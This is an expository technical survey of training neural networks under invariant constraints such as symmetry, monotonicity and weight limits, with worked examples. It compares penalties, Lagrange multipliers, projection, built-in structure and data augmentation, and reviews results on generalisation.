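# Training neural networks under explicit invariant constraints: methods, and effects on capability and generalisation

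## What an invariant constraint is

An invariant constraint is a stated property that a designer imposes on a neural network or its weights during training. For example, a designer may require that an image classifier give the same answer when a picture is rotated, that a matrix of weights keep a fixed size, that most weights equal zero, or that a language model answer a question the same way whatever irrelevant remark comes before it. Researchers have imposed such constraints on image classifiers, on models of molecules and other physical systems, and on language models. They hope to produce networks that perform better on new data or whose behaviour people can check, but the constraints may make a network worse at its task.

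### Networks and how they train

A neural network is a function f(x) with many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − τ∇L(θ), where τ is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Theorists often study gradient flow, the idealised version with infinitely small steps, because it lets them describe training with a differential equation.

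Most language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and gives each token a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, and each block adds a correction, so that x becomes x + φ(x). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each block first rescales the vector to a standard size with a normalisation layer, then applies either attention or a layer of neurons. Attention moves information between tokens. It scores each pair of tokens by comparing a "query" vector from one with a "key" vector from the other, turns the scores into proportions, and mixes the tokens' "value" vectors in those proportions. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron's output on a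 given input is its activation.

A low training loss is weak evidence of generalisation, since the network may have memorised the examples. Held-out performance is performance on fresh examples from the same source. Out-of-distribution performance is performance on examples from a different source, and it can be far worse. Chen (2025), in *Constraint Breeds Generalization*, used a simulated oscillator to turn images of handwritten digits into signals over time, trained each small network at one of 12 damping settings, and then tested it at all 12. Every architecture did well at its own training setting. Spiking networks, whose units emit discrete pulses, failed badly on damped signals if they had trained on expanding, undamped ones, but held up across the range if they had trained at mild damping. This is a small demonstration, with images of only 64 pixels each, but it shows that performance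 at the training setting can be a poor guide to performance at other settings.

### The definition

Training under a constraint means solving the problem

minimise L(θ) subject to C(θ) = 0,

where C is a function that equals zero exactly when the property holds. An upper limit fits the same form if C measures the excess over the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, stress what separates this from ordinary trade-offs: a solution that violates the constraint is inadmissible, however low its loss. A hard constraint holds exactly, because of the architecture or a correction after each step. A soft constraint is a penalty in the loss, so that training may violate the property at a price. Both belong to the wider family of regularisers, a word for anything that makes training favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

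An invariant constraint may apply to the function that the network computes, to its weights, or to its internal activations. Constraints on the function include invariance, where the output stays the same when a transformation g is applied to the input, f(gx) = f(x), and equivariance, where the output changes in a matching way, f(gx) = g f(x). A constraint on the weights might keep the norm of a matrix fixed, and a constraint on the activations might let only a few neurons respond to any one input.

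Constraints on weights are the easiest to check, because anyone can read the weights directly. A constraint on outputs or activations covers every possible input, but training examines only some of them. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes a network trained to learn a curve that never turns back. The penalty, applied at a grid of points, fell to zero while the curve still broke the rule between those points. Much of the subject therefore consists of finding conditions on the weights that imply the wanted behaviour of the function. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) gives an example using a linear network f(x) = Wx and a matrix R that rotates an image by 90 degrees. The output is unaffected by the rotation if WRx = Wx for every x. This is equivalent to W(I − R) = 0, where I is the identity matrix, so a single equation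 in the weights replaces a condition on every possible image.

### Properties that training conserves by itself

Some quantities stay fixed during training although nobody asked for it. The smallest example is a network with two weights, f(x) = abx, which Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, use to introduce the subject. Write s for the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. Under gradient flow the weights change at the rates

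da/dt = −bs and db/dt = −as,

so the rate of change of a² − b² is 2a(−bs) − 2b(−as) = 0. The slope s cancels, and with it the data and the choice of loss.

If the data lie on the line y = 6x, infinitely many pairs (a, b) fit perfectly: all those with ab = 6, including (6, 1), (3, 2) and (1.5, 4). Gradient flow conserves a² − b², which equals 3 at the starting point a = 2, b = 1. It therefore ends at the positive pair that satisfies both ab = 6 and a² − b² = 3, which is roughly a = 2.77, b = 2.16.

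Finite step sizes, weight decay and a change of optimiser can all break the conservation of a² − b². One step of gradient descent with step size τ multiplies a² − b² by 1 − τ²s². For the single example x = 1, y = 6, a loss of half the squared error and τ = 0.01, the first step moves (a, b) from (2, 1) to (2.04, 1.08), and the difference falls from 3 to 2.9952. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) bounds the expected drift under SGD by a multiple of the sum of the squared step sizes, provided that the gradients stay bounded, which is not always the case in deep networks. If weight decay also shrinks each weight at a constant rate λ, the difference decays as 3e^(−2λt). Adam is a popular optimiser that adapts the step for each weight. In a simplified form of it, only the sign of each gradient matters, so every weight moves at the same speed. This conserves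 |a| − |b| instead, which stays at 1, and training ends at a = 3, b = 2.

Larger networks have similar conserved quantities. For each ReLU neuron, gradient flow conserves the squared length of its outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights, and for an attention layer with query and key matrices Q and K it conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ. These quantities are not invariant constraints in the sense defined above, because their values come from the random starting point and no designer stated them. They can become constraints if a designer chooses their values, and Marcotte and colleagues note that some optimisation schemes drive such quantities to a chosen value to speed up training.

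### Four hard cases

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under SGD it is exactly equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, so it encourages small weights but does not guarantee any particular size. With some other optimisers, weight decay does limit the size of the weights. Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of its update, moves each weight by a fixed step η. A weight of size 1/λ loses η to decay and can gain at most η from the update, so it can never grow past 1/λ. For Muon, an optimiser that treats the weights as matrices, the corresponding limit is on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives both limits. Its analysis suggests that Lion's limit also applies to AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, but it could not establish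 that AdamW converges to a solution of the constrained problem. *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ₁ Norm* (2025) reports that AdamW's weights stay within the limit in practice when they start small and λ = 0.01, although the limit is then 100 and may be too loose to affect training.

A convolution slides one small filter of weights across an image. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, treats it as the standard hard constraint, equivalent to a layer that connects every pixel to every neuron, with most of the connections deleted and the rest forced to share values. The architecture guarantees this sharing, but the property people usually cite, translation equivariance of the whole network, holds only approximately: when the image shifts, the network's response does not shift exactly with it. One reason is that most convolutional networks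 also shrink the image, by pooling or by skipping positions. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) identifies these operations as the reason a tiny shift can change the output greatly. In a test on handwritten digits, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that accuracy peaked where the shift was a multiple of the pooling step and dropped in between. Blank padding at the image's edges also weakens equivariance because it gives the network information about a pixel's position, as *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) points out.

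Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, such as rotated pictures with unchanged labels. In general, it encourages invariance but does not guarantee it. Duan and Montúfar find that for linear networks trained with squared error on every rotation of every image in the training set, the best solution is the same as for a network with invariance built in. They trained a two-layer linear network on 1,000 digit images in all four orientations, and the weights that invariance requires to be equal converged to nearly the same values. When they used a fixed-strength penalty on departures from invariance instead, some departure remained. The equivalence is in doubt for nonlinear classifiers, and they cite experiments in which networks trained with augmentation failed to learn genuine invariance.

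Early stopping means ending training when held-out performance stops improving. It is a regulariser and may well favour solutions near the starting point, but it is not a constraint, because the designer has not stated a property that the final network could satisfy or violate. If the designer declared that no weight may move more than a distance r from its starting value, and enforced this, staying near the starting point would become a constraint.

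### What designers hope for, and what can go wrong

The main hope is that a constraint will improve generalisation. Many settings of the weights fit the training data but fail on other inputs. If a constraint rules out a large share of these settings in advance, fewer remain to be ruled out by the data, so a smaller dataset should suffice.

Another hope is that a constraint makes the network easier to trust or understand. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a stated constraint level is a claim that is true or false, so others can check and contest it. A network with few nonzero weights might also give a person less to trace. These benefits have to be tested empirically, and a network can satisfy a constraint perfectly without becoming any easier to understand.

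A constraint can exclude the best function. In the two-weight network, suppose a designer requires a = b. The slope ab is then a square and cannot be negative, so if the data lie on y = −2x, the closest the network can come is a flat line. The constraint is misspecified because the true task does not satisfy it. Wilson concludes that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and prefers a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. In his illustration, a 15th-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every data size he tried. His argument is strong when the aim is accuracy, but weaker when the property is itself the requirement, because data can override a preference.

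Even a correct constraint can make the best function harder to find. In *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, Xie and Smidt (2025) built a small "teacher" network with a known symmetry and trained a "student" with the same symmetry built in, so a perfect solution existed. In the student, three hidden neurons each had one weight, θ₁, on their own input and another, θ₂, on their neighbours' inputs. When θ₁ = θ₂, the three neurons are identical and receive identical updates, so they stay identical. Gradient descent therefore cannot cross the line θ₁ = θ₂, which splits the space of allowed weights in two. Students that started on the wrong side settled in a poor minimum. When Xie and Smidt removed the constraint and continued training from that minimum, the network temporarily broke the symmetry, left the minimum and reached a perfect solution that was symmetric again, with its neurons in a different order.

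### Three ways to measure the cost

Capability here means how well a network does its task, measured by held-out loss, accuracy or benchmark score. To tell whether a constraint reduces capability, researchers must compare the constrained network with an ordinary one that matches it in number of parameters (weights), amount of training data, or compute, measured in arithmetic operations or training time.

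The choice matters because constraints change how many times a network uses each weight. A 3 × 3 convolution filter has nine weights and uses each of them about 50,000 times on an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A layer that connects every pixel to every other uses each weight once. Counting parameters therefore greatly understates how much computation the convolution needs.

*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports that an image classifier with built-in rotation symmetry beat its ordinary version in nearly all settings on a 100-category dataset, using about a third of the parameters. That result doesn't show which is better at equal compute. In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) cite an earlier study in which rotation-invariant networks typically performed better at equal parameters but took far longer to train. Their own design for mirror symmetry avoids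 this slowdown. It separates features that stay the same under mirroring from features that change sign, which forces half the entries of each weight matrix to zero and halves the arithmetic. As these networks grew, their accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary ones.

Comparing networks at equal data can give a different result from comparing them at equal compute. In Duan and Montúfar's digit experiment, the hard-wired and augmented networks started from the same 1,000 images and reached similar accuracy, so the constraint gave almost no benefit at equal data. But the augmented network processed four times as many examples with about four times as many weights, so the hard-wired network was clearly better at equal compute.

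## Penalties, multipliers, projection and built-in structure

A designer can enforce a constraint by adding a fixed penalty to the loss, adjusting the strength of the penalty during training, moving the weights back onto the allowed set after each step, or building the network so that it cannot violate the constraint. Data augmentation supplies examples that may lead training to the same solution, but it does not enforce the constraint.

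A problem with two weights is enough to compare these methods. Take the network f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and two training examples: the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, and the input (0, 1) with the answer 3. The squared-error loss is

L = (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 3)²,

which is zero at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3. Now suppose the output must stay the same when the two inputs swap places. This holds for every input exactly when w₁ = w₂. The best solution that satisfies the constraint is w₁ = w₂ = 2, with a loss of 2. No invariant function can fit both examples, because each is the other with its inputs swapped and their answers differ.

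The algebra is simpler in terms of the average m = (w₁ + w₂)/2 and the gap u = w₂ − w₁:

L = 2(m − 2)² + (u − 2)²/2.

The constraint is u = 0. Without it, the gap settles at 2.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest method adds a term λR(θ) to the loss, where R measures the violation of the constraint and λ is a fixed coefficient. If R = u², where u = w₁ − w₂ is the gap between the two weights, the total loss (u − 2)²/2 + λu² is lowest at u = 2/(1 + 2λ).

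| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Gap | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.05 | 0.095 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 1.995 | 2.005 | 0.010 | 1.98 |
| Exact constraint | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No finite λ closes the gap, because the squared penalty is almost flat near u = 0, while the task loss still has a nonzero slope there. A large λ also forces smaller steps, because gradient descent on the penalised loss diverges if the step size exceeds 1/(1 + 2λ). This limit is 1 without the penalty and 0.048 at λ = 10.

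A penalty of c|u|, on the absolute size of the gap, leaves a gap of 2 − c when c is below 2 and closes it completely when c is 2 or more. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* notes that, in general, a linear penalty can be exact at a finite coefficient, while a squared one is usually exact only in the limit. But in a real problem nobody knows the threshold in advance, and gradient steps jump back and forth across the kink at zero.

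### Multipliers that adjust during training

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds μu to the loss and treats the multiplier μ as something to learn. It alternates between two steps:

1. Minimise L + μu over the weights, holding μ fixed.
2. Increase μ by η times the remaining violation u, where η is the dual step size.

Researchers call this dual ascent. In the example, the first step gives u = 2 − μ. Starting from μ = 0 with η = 0.5, the multiplier takes the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The multiplier converges to 2 and the gap to zero. When the constraint is an upper limit, the multiplier is also kept at or above zero, so that its term never lowers the loss when the limit is exceeded.

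The multiplier's final value of 2 is the rate at which the lowest achievable loss starts to fall as the constraint is relaxed. If the designer allowed a gap of ε, that loss would be 2 − 2ε + ε²/2, so a gap of 0.1 would reduce it by about 0.2. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses multipliers in this way to measure how much each requirement reduces performance.

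Minimising fully at every round takes too much compute for a large network, so in practice training alternates small gradient steps on the weights with small updates to the multipliers. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is then the special case η = 0.

Multipliers can oscillate. In the example, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − η, so the gap alternates between 2 and −2 forever at η = 2 and grows at larger η. The augmented Lagrangian method reduces this oscillation by combining a multiplier term with a squared penalty, μu + λu². Its standard update raises μ by 2λu, which divides the gap by 1 + 2λ each round. With λ = 1, the gap goes from 0.67 to 0.22 to 0.07, so the method converges to the exact solution with only a moderate penalty.

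### Projection after each step

Projection takes an ordinary gradient step and then replaces the weights with the nearest ones that satisfy the constraint. When the constraint is w₁ = w₂, it replaces both weights with their average. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the gradient step leads to (0.2, 0.6) and the projection to (0.4, 0.4). The next round ends at (0.72, 0.72), and later rounds approach (2, 2).

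Projecting only once, at the end of training, can give a worse solution than projecting throughout training. It works here because the average of 1 and 3 is 2, which is also the best constrained solution. If the second example counted four times as much, the loss would be (w₁ − 1)² + 4(w₂ − 3)². Averaging the unconstrained solution would still give 2, with a loss of 5, while the best constrained solution would be 2.6, with a loss of 3.2.

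Projection is attractive when the nearest allowed point is easy to compute, as when it involves setting negative weights to zero, rescaling a matrix to a fixed norm, or keeping only the k largest weights. For some smooth constraints on matrices, the optimiser can instead move along the allowed set. Projection is harder for constraints on behaviour. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, note that there is no straightforward way to project a network onto the set of fair networks.

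### Structure that cannot break the rule

A designer can also build the network so that it cannot represent the forbidden solutions. In the example, the network would use a single weight w in both places, and the loss would be 2(w − 2)² + 2. The constraint then holds before, during and after training.

Sharing weights enforces equalities between them. For other properties, the designer has to find an architecture that has the property at every setting of its weights. Monotone networks, whose output never falls when a chosen input rises, are a standard case. A lender might use one so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score.

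*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) describes the usual way to build a monotonic network. Each layer computes σ(Wx + b), where the activation function σ never decreases. If no entry of W is negative, raising an input cannot lower the layer's output, and a stack of such layers has the same property. To keep the entries non-negative, the designer sets each one to |v| or v² and trains v, which can take any value. With v², the gradient with respect to v contains a factor of 2v, so a weight close to zero changes slowly and one at exactly zero never changes.

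This construction can exclude much more than the designer intended. ReLU is convex, so its graph never bends downwards, and layers with non-negative weights preserve convexity. A ReLU network of this kind can therefore represent a rising curve that gets steeper but not one that levels off. Older designs used S-shaped activations instead, but these can make gradients vanish, and their outputs are bounded.

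Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights can fit any finite set of points consistent with monotonicity if it has four layers that alternate between two kinds of activation. One kind, such as ReLU, is constant for negative inputs, and the other, such as its reflection −ReLU(−z), is constant for positive inputs. They also design a layer that puts no restriction on its weight matrix W. The layer splits W into its positive part W⁺ and negative part W⁻, then computes W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b. Neither product can fall as x rises, because σ(−x) never rises and multiplying it by the non-positive W⁻ reverses its direction.

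On five tabular datasets, this design matched or beat earlier monotone methods. For instance, it predicted heart disease with 94% accuracy, while the others reached at most 90%. The comparison did not include an unconstrained network, so it measures how much accuracy is lost through a poor construction, not through monotonicity itself.

Another way to build in a property is to change the input. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) proposes mapping all transformed versions of an input to the same representative before they reach the network. In the two-weight problem, the designer could sort the two values in each input so that the larger comes first. Both training inputs then become (1, 0), so the network gives them the same answer whatever its weights are, and the best loss is again 2. The method can also handle rotation by any angle, which produces infinitely many versions, although for images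 the pixel grid makes the invariance slightly inexact.

### Data augmentation

In the two-weight problem, augmentation adds the swapped examples: (0, 1) with the answer 1, and (1, 0) with the answer 3. Averaged over the original and swapped pairs, the loss becomes

2 + 2(m − 2)² + u²/2,

and its minimum is the constrained solution, w₁ = w₂ = 2. This explains why augmentation can succeed where a penalty leaves a gap. The original examples favour a gap of 2, and the penalty has to work against them. The swapped examples favour a gap of −2 equally strongly, so the two effects cancel.

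The outcome depends on which examples the designer adds and on the loss. With only the first swapped example, the best weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, which violate the constraint. With absolute error instead of squared error, all weights between 1 and 3 fit the four examples equally well, including w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 2.5, so the loss does not favour the invariant solutions.

Multipliers can also control data augmentation. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) imposes invariance as a constraint, so the mix of transformations adapts during training. It reports better generalisation on augmentation benchmarks. Other researchers use multipliers to gradually enforce a network's symmetry more strictly.

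### The case for stated tolerances

Suppose a gap of up to 0.1 is acceptable in the two-weight problem. With the squared penalty, the designer has to find by trial and error that λ = 9.5 produces this gap. With the constraint u² ≤ 0.01, dual ascent finds the same value during training. Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers should state the tolerance whenever a property is a requirement rather than a preference. They criticise the fixed weighted sum, which adds a constant multiple of the constrained quantity to the loss, but not classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations.

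Tuning the penalty coefficient takes a lot of compute because each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier with the constraint that at least half its weights be zero. A search over coefficients took seven runs to come within one percentage point of the target, whereas a multiplier method can reach it in a single run.

They also trained a linear classifier on 400 points, requiring it to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, up to 100, as penalty coefficients and as dual step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, with 84% accuracy. None of the coefficients did, and the closest that satisfied the constraint gave 75%, with 74% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient, so the test shows that multipliers are easier to tune but doesn't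 show that they reach better solutions. The extra training time was about 5% in this test and under 2% in the digit test.

In some problems, no penalty coefficient gives the correct solution. One of their examples is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to an upper limit on sin x. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. But the weighted sum cos x + c sin x is always lowest at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, it is lowest at π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, it is lowest at 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives a cos x of 1 instead of 0.87.

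A stated tolerance can be checked, and it is hard to loosen without anyone noticing. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes a requirement but can look like routine tuning.

Chamon and colleagues supply a theory for this approach. They minimise an expected loss subject to upper limits on other expected losses, such as the loss on one group of people. Dual ascent is designed to find the best value of a related problem, called the dual, which can differ from the true constrained optimum when the original problem is not convex. They prove that the difference is at most (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ). Δ is the total size of the multipliers, M limits how steeply the losses change, and ζ is the sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. ν is the error when the network approximates an average of functions it can represent. This error is small for large networks,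 so non-convexity should matter less for them. Their theorem also provides a solution that satisfies each constraint on new data up to the sampling error, whereas standard learning theory covers only the sum of the loss and the penalty.

### Where multipliers fail

A good dual value does not guarantee that the network satisfies the constraints at the end of training. In a fairness task studied by Elenter and colleagues, each constraint but one was violated on 30 to 45% of iterations after accuracy had settled. At least one constraint was violated on 85% of iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would probably have produced a network that violated a constraint. The usual guarantee applies to a network chosen at random from all those saved during training, which is impractical. Elenter and colleagues prove that the violation is small without random selection if the network is rich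 enough, but the proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss at the best multipliers.

The augmented Lagrangian reduces this problem. On the cosine example, plain multipliers either oscillated or got stuck at an end of the interval, while a damped update equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian found the right answer at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tested. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that the method can close the gap between the dual and the original problem even without convexity. The proof's conditions include twice-differentiable losses and constraints, which smooth activations can provide but ReLU generally does not. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which fine-tunes language models with constraints on individual examples, also found that the augmented Lagrangian outperformed the standard one.

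*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* compares the methods directly. The researchers trained small networks on 100 noisy points to learn a non-decreasing curve, then checked the slope at 10,000 positions. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

| Method | Runs with no violation | Average share of positions violating | Error on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 24% | 0.078 |
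| Fixed-form penalty on violations | 2 | 0.6% | 0.092 |
| Plain multipliers | 2 | 2.0% | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.5% | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable | 100 | 0% | 0.096 |
| Monotone architecture | 100 | 0% | 0.085 |

The penalty and the multipliers both failed because they produce a gradient only where the curve violates the constraint. Once the violations are gone, further training on the data can bring them back. The neural slack variable is a second network whose outputs are always positive. Training pulls the main network's slope towards these outputs, even after the violations are gone.

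With the penalty, the steepest remaining fall in an average run had a slope of about −0.0003, which would be harmless in many applications. In option pricing, however, even a slight violation of the no-arbitrage rules can disrupt the models that use the prices. Some rise in training error was unavoidable, because the true curve sloped slightly downward in the middle.

The monotone architecture had the lowest error among the methods that always satisfied the constraint, but when the main network used sine-wave activations, the slack method had a lower error (0.071 against 0.081). The slack method relies on checking many points, which becomes harder as inputs are added. In a test that required convex functions of four or five inputs, neither the slack method nor the penalty satisfied the constraint in any run. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* therefore recommends built-in structure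 wherever a suitable architecture exists.

Chamon and colleagues assume that some network satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which keeps the multipliers finite. This assumption fails in the two-weight problem if the designer writes the constraint as u² ≤ 0. No weights satisfy that constraint with room to spare, and the required multiplier is infinite, although u = 0 is easy to achieve by other means. When no network can satisfy the constraints at all, the multiplier never stops growing, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful warning.

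Stating a tolerance doesn't always remove the trial and error. In one experiment, Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier under a limit on its loss on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5, which a fixed coefficient could not have done. The classifier was more accurate on ordinary images than one trained only on adversarial images. But training took two to five times as many passes through the data, and the researchers chose the limits by trial and error to obtain particular levels of robustness.

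### Hard-wiring, augmentation and penalties compared

Duan and Montúfar compare hard-wired invariance, augmentation and a penalty in a setting simple enough for exact results. Their linear networks multiply the input by several matrices in turn, so f(x) = Wx, where W is the product of the matrices. A narrow layer of r neurons limits W to rank r, so the output depends on only r combinations of the inputs. This rank limit makes the problem non-convex, because the average of two rank-r matrices can have a higher rank. The loss is squared error, and the transformations all come from repeating a single transformation that eventually returns the input to where it started, as four quarter turns do.

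The match between hard-wiring and full augmentation holds if the transformations preserve the length of every input vector. Quarter turns of an image do, since they only rearrange its pixels. With a penalty λ‖W(I − R)‖², where R is the transformation, the best solution moves continuously towards the hard-wired one and reaches it only as λ goes to infinity, much as the gap of 2/(1 + 2λ) closes only in that limit. None of the three methods creates a poor local minimum, because every point where the gradient vanishes is either the best solution or a saddle, from which some direction leads downhill. The penalty can add more saddles.

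Augmentation works so well here partly because the networks are linear. Averaging any network's outputs over all rotations of the input gives an invariant function, which under a convex loss such as squared error does at least as well on the augmented data as the original network. If the network is linear, the average is another linear map of no higher rank, so the same architecture can represent it. Averaging a nonlinear network may require one copy of it per rotation. A single network of the original size may be unable to represent the result, in which case the best solution available may not be invariant.

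Duan and Montúfar's experiments are mildly encouraging on this point. Late in training, two-layer networks with several nonlinear activations reached a similar loss whether they used augmentation or built-in invariance, but more expressive networks had more difficulty learning the invariance from data.

*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) studies how the weights of nonlinear networks change during training, rather than which weights are best. Under full augmentation, if every layer is equivariant when training starts, every layer stays equivariant. But the set of weights with this property may be unstable, so that a small departure from it grows.

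Their remedy is to add a penalty (γ/2)‖Y‖², where Y is the part of the weights that breaks the symmetry. They derive the bound

d/dt (½‖Y‖²) ≤ (K − σ − γ)‖Y‖².

Here σ is a lower bound on the curvature of the augmented loss in the symmetry-breaking directions and may be negative. K accounts for higher-order effects and depends on how far from symmetry training starts. If γ is greater than K − σ, Y shrinks exponentially to zero.

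A finite penalty can therefore produce exact symmetry when combined with augmentation, which removes the slope that pushes the weights away from the symmetric set. Without augmentation, a finite penalty left a gap in the two-weight problem. The proof requires continuous-time training on all transformations in equal proportion, bounded third derivatives, and layers compatible with the symmetry, such as convolution filters whose shape is unchanged by a quarter turn.

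Nordenfors and Flinth tested the result on small convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits, with random rotations as the augmentation. The networks started from nearly symmetric weights. At γ = 100, the weights stayed close to symmetric with or without augmentation. At γ = 1, only the augmented networks stayed close, and at γ = 0.0001 they drifted away too. The experiment measured distance from symmetry, not accuracy, so it does not show whether this combination generalises better than built-in equivariance.

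## Building known symmetries into a network

Designers sometimes know how a change to the input should affect the output. When a molecule rotates, for example, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A designer can tie weights together to guarantee this behaviour before training starts.

### Groups of transformations

A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the transformation that undoes each member, and the result of performing any two members in a row. The rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. The possible reorderings of m objects form a group with m! members (m × (m − 1) × … × 1). Rotations by any angle form a continuous group, which has infinitely many members.

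The orbit of an input is the set of all the versions the group can produce from it, such as the four orientations of a picture under quarter turns. An invariant function gives the same output for every input in an orbit.

### How a symmetry ties weights together

Take a linear layer that receives four numbers arranged in a ring and returns four numbers. Its weights form a 4 × 4 matrix, so 16 of them are free. Now require that shifting the input one place round the ring also shifts the output one place. The weight from position 1 to position 2 must then equal the weight from 2 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 back to 1. The same holds for every other offset, so the matrix has the form

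```
a  d  c  b
b  a  d  c
c  b  a  d
d  c  b  a
```

with only 4 free weights. This is a convolution on a ring. If the layer had to respect all 24 reorderings of the positions, it would have 2 free weights: one from each position to itself and one between any two different positions.

If the layer instead returns a single number that must not change when the input is shifted, all its weights are equal and it can compute only a multiple of the sum. A network that began with such a layer could not distinguish (1, 1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 1, 0). Designers therefore stack equivariant layers, which preserve the arrangement, and make the result invariant only at the end, by taking the average or maximum over positions. ReLU preserves the symmetry because it acts on each number separately. An equivariant layer can, for example, compute ReLU(xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ − 1) at every position i. The maximum over positions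 is 1 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 0, 1, 0), so the network detects two neighbouring 1s wherever they occur.

Rotations of images work in a similar way. A layer applies each filter in four orientations, producing four maps. Rotating the image by a quarter turn rotates each map and moves the four maps one place in a cycle. Later layers tie their weights so that their outputs rotate and cycle in the same way.

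### Averaging over a group

Averaging f(gx) over all transformations g in a group makes any function f invariant, as with the rotations in the previous section. For equivariance, the designer transforms the input, applies f, undoes the transformation on the output, and averages the results:

(Qf)(x) = average over g of g⁻¹f(gx).

Applying this to an arbitrary 4 × 4 matrix and the shifts of a ring replaces each weight with the mean of the four weights that share its offset, which gives the tied matrix above.

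Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, use averaging to split a function into a symmetric part and a remainder whose average is zero. If the distribution of inputs has the symmetry too, the two parts are orthogonal, so Qf is the closest symmetric function to f. The two-weight network of the previous section splits as

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = m(x₁ + x₂) + (u/2)(x₂ − x₁),

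where m is the average weight and u is the gap. The first term is unchanged when the inputs swap places, and the second changes sign. Averaging therefore removes the gap and leaves m alone.

If a network's weights are untied, averaging its outputs over a symmetry group requires one forward pass per transformation in the group. When the group is large, practitioners use test-time augmentation, which averages over a random sample of the transformations and makes the output only approximately invariant.

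### The gain in generalisation

Elesedy and Zaidi prove that averaging a function over a symmetry lowers its expected squared error on new data by exactly the squared size of the part that averaging removes. The proof assumes that the true function and the distribution of inputs both have the symmetry. Earlier theory mostly gave worst-case upper bounds, which left open the possibility that ordinary training finds a symmetric function on its own, in which case building in the symmetry would not help.

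For linear regression the gain has a formula. Suppose the inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, the k outputs contain noise of variance σ², and an equivariant map has s free weights. With n training examples, where n is greater than d + 1, averaging the ordinary least-squares solution reduces its expected error by

σ²(dk − s)/(n − d − 1).

On the ring of four positions, least squares with n examples adds an error of 16σ²/(n − 5) to the unavoidable noise. Averaging removes 12σ²/(n − 5) of this, or three quarters. With 17 examples the added error falls from 1.33σ² to 0.33σ², and with 105 examples it falls from 0.16σ² to 0.04σ². The absolute gain shrinks as data accumulate, though the proportion stays the same.

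The gain depends on how many free weights the symmetry removes. For a single output computed from 100 inputs, invariance to every reordering removes 99 of the 100 weights, while invariance to flipping the sign of one input removes only one. When there are fewer examples than inputs, many weight settings fit the data, and least squares gives the smallest, which may not be symmetric. Averaging can therefore help even without noise.

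Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, cover curved functions. Kernel ridge regression predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and penalises rough functions. With a similarity measure that ignores the group's transformations, the error beyond the noise shrinks in proportion to

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

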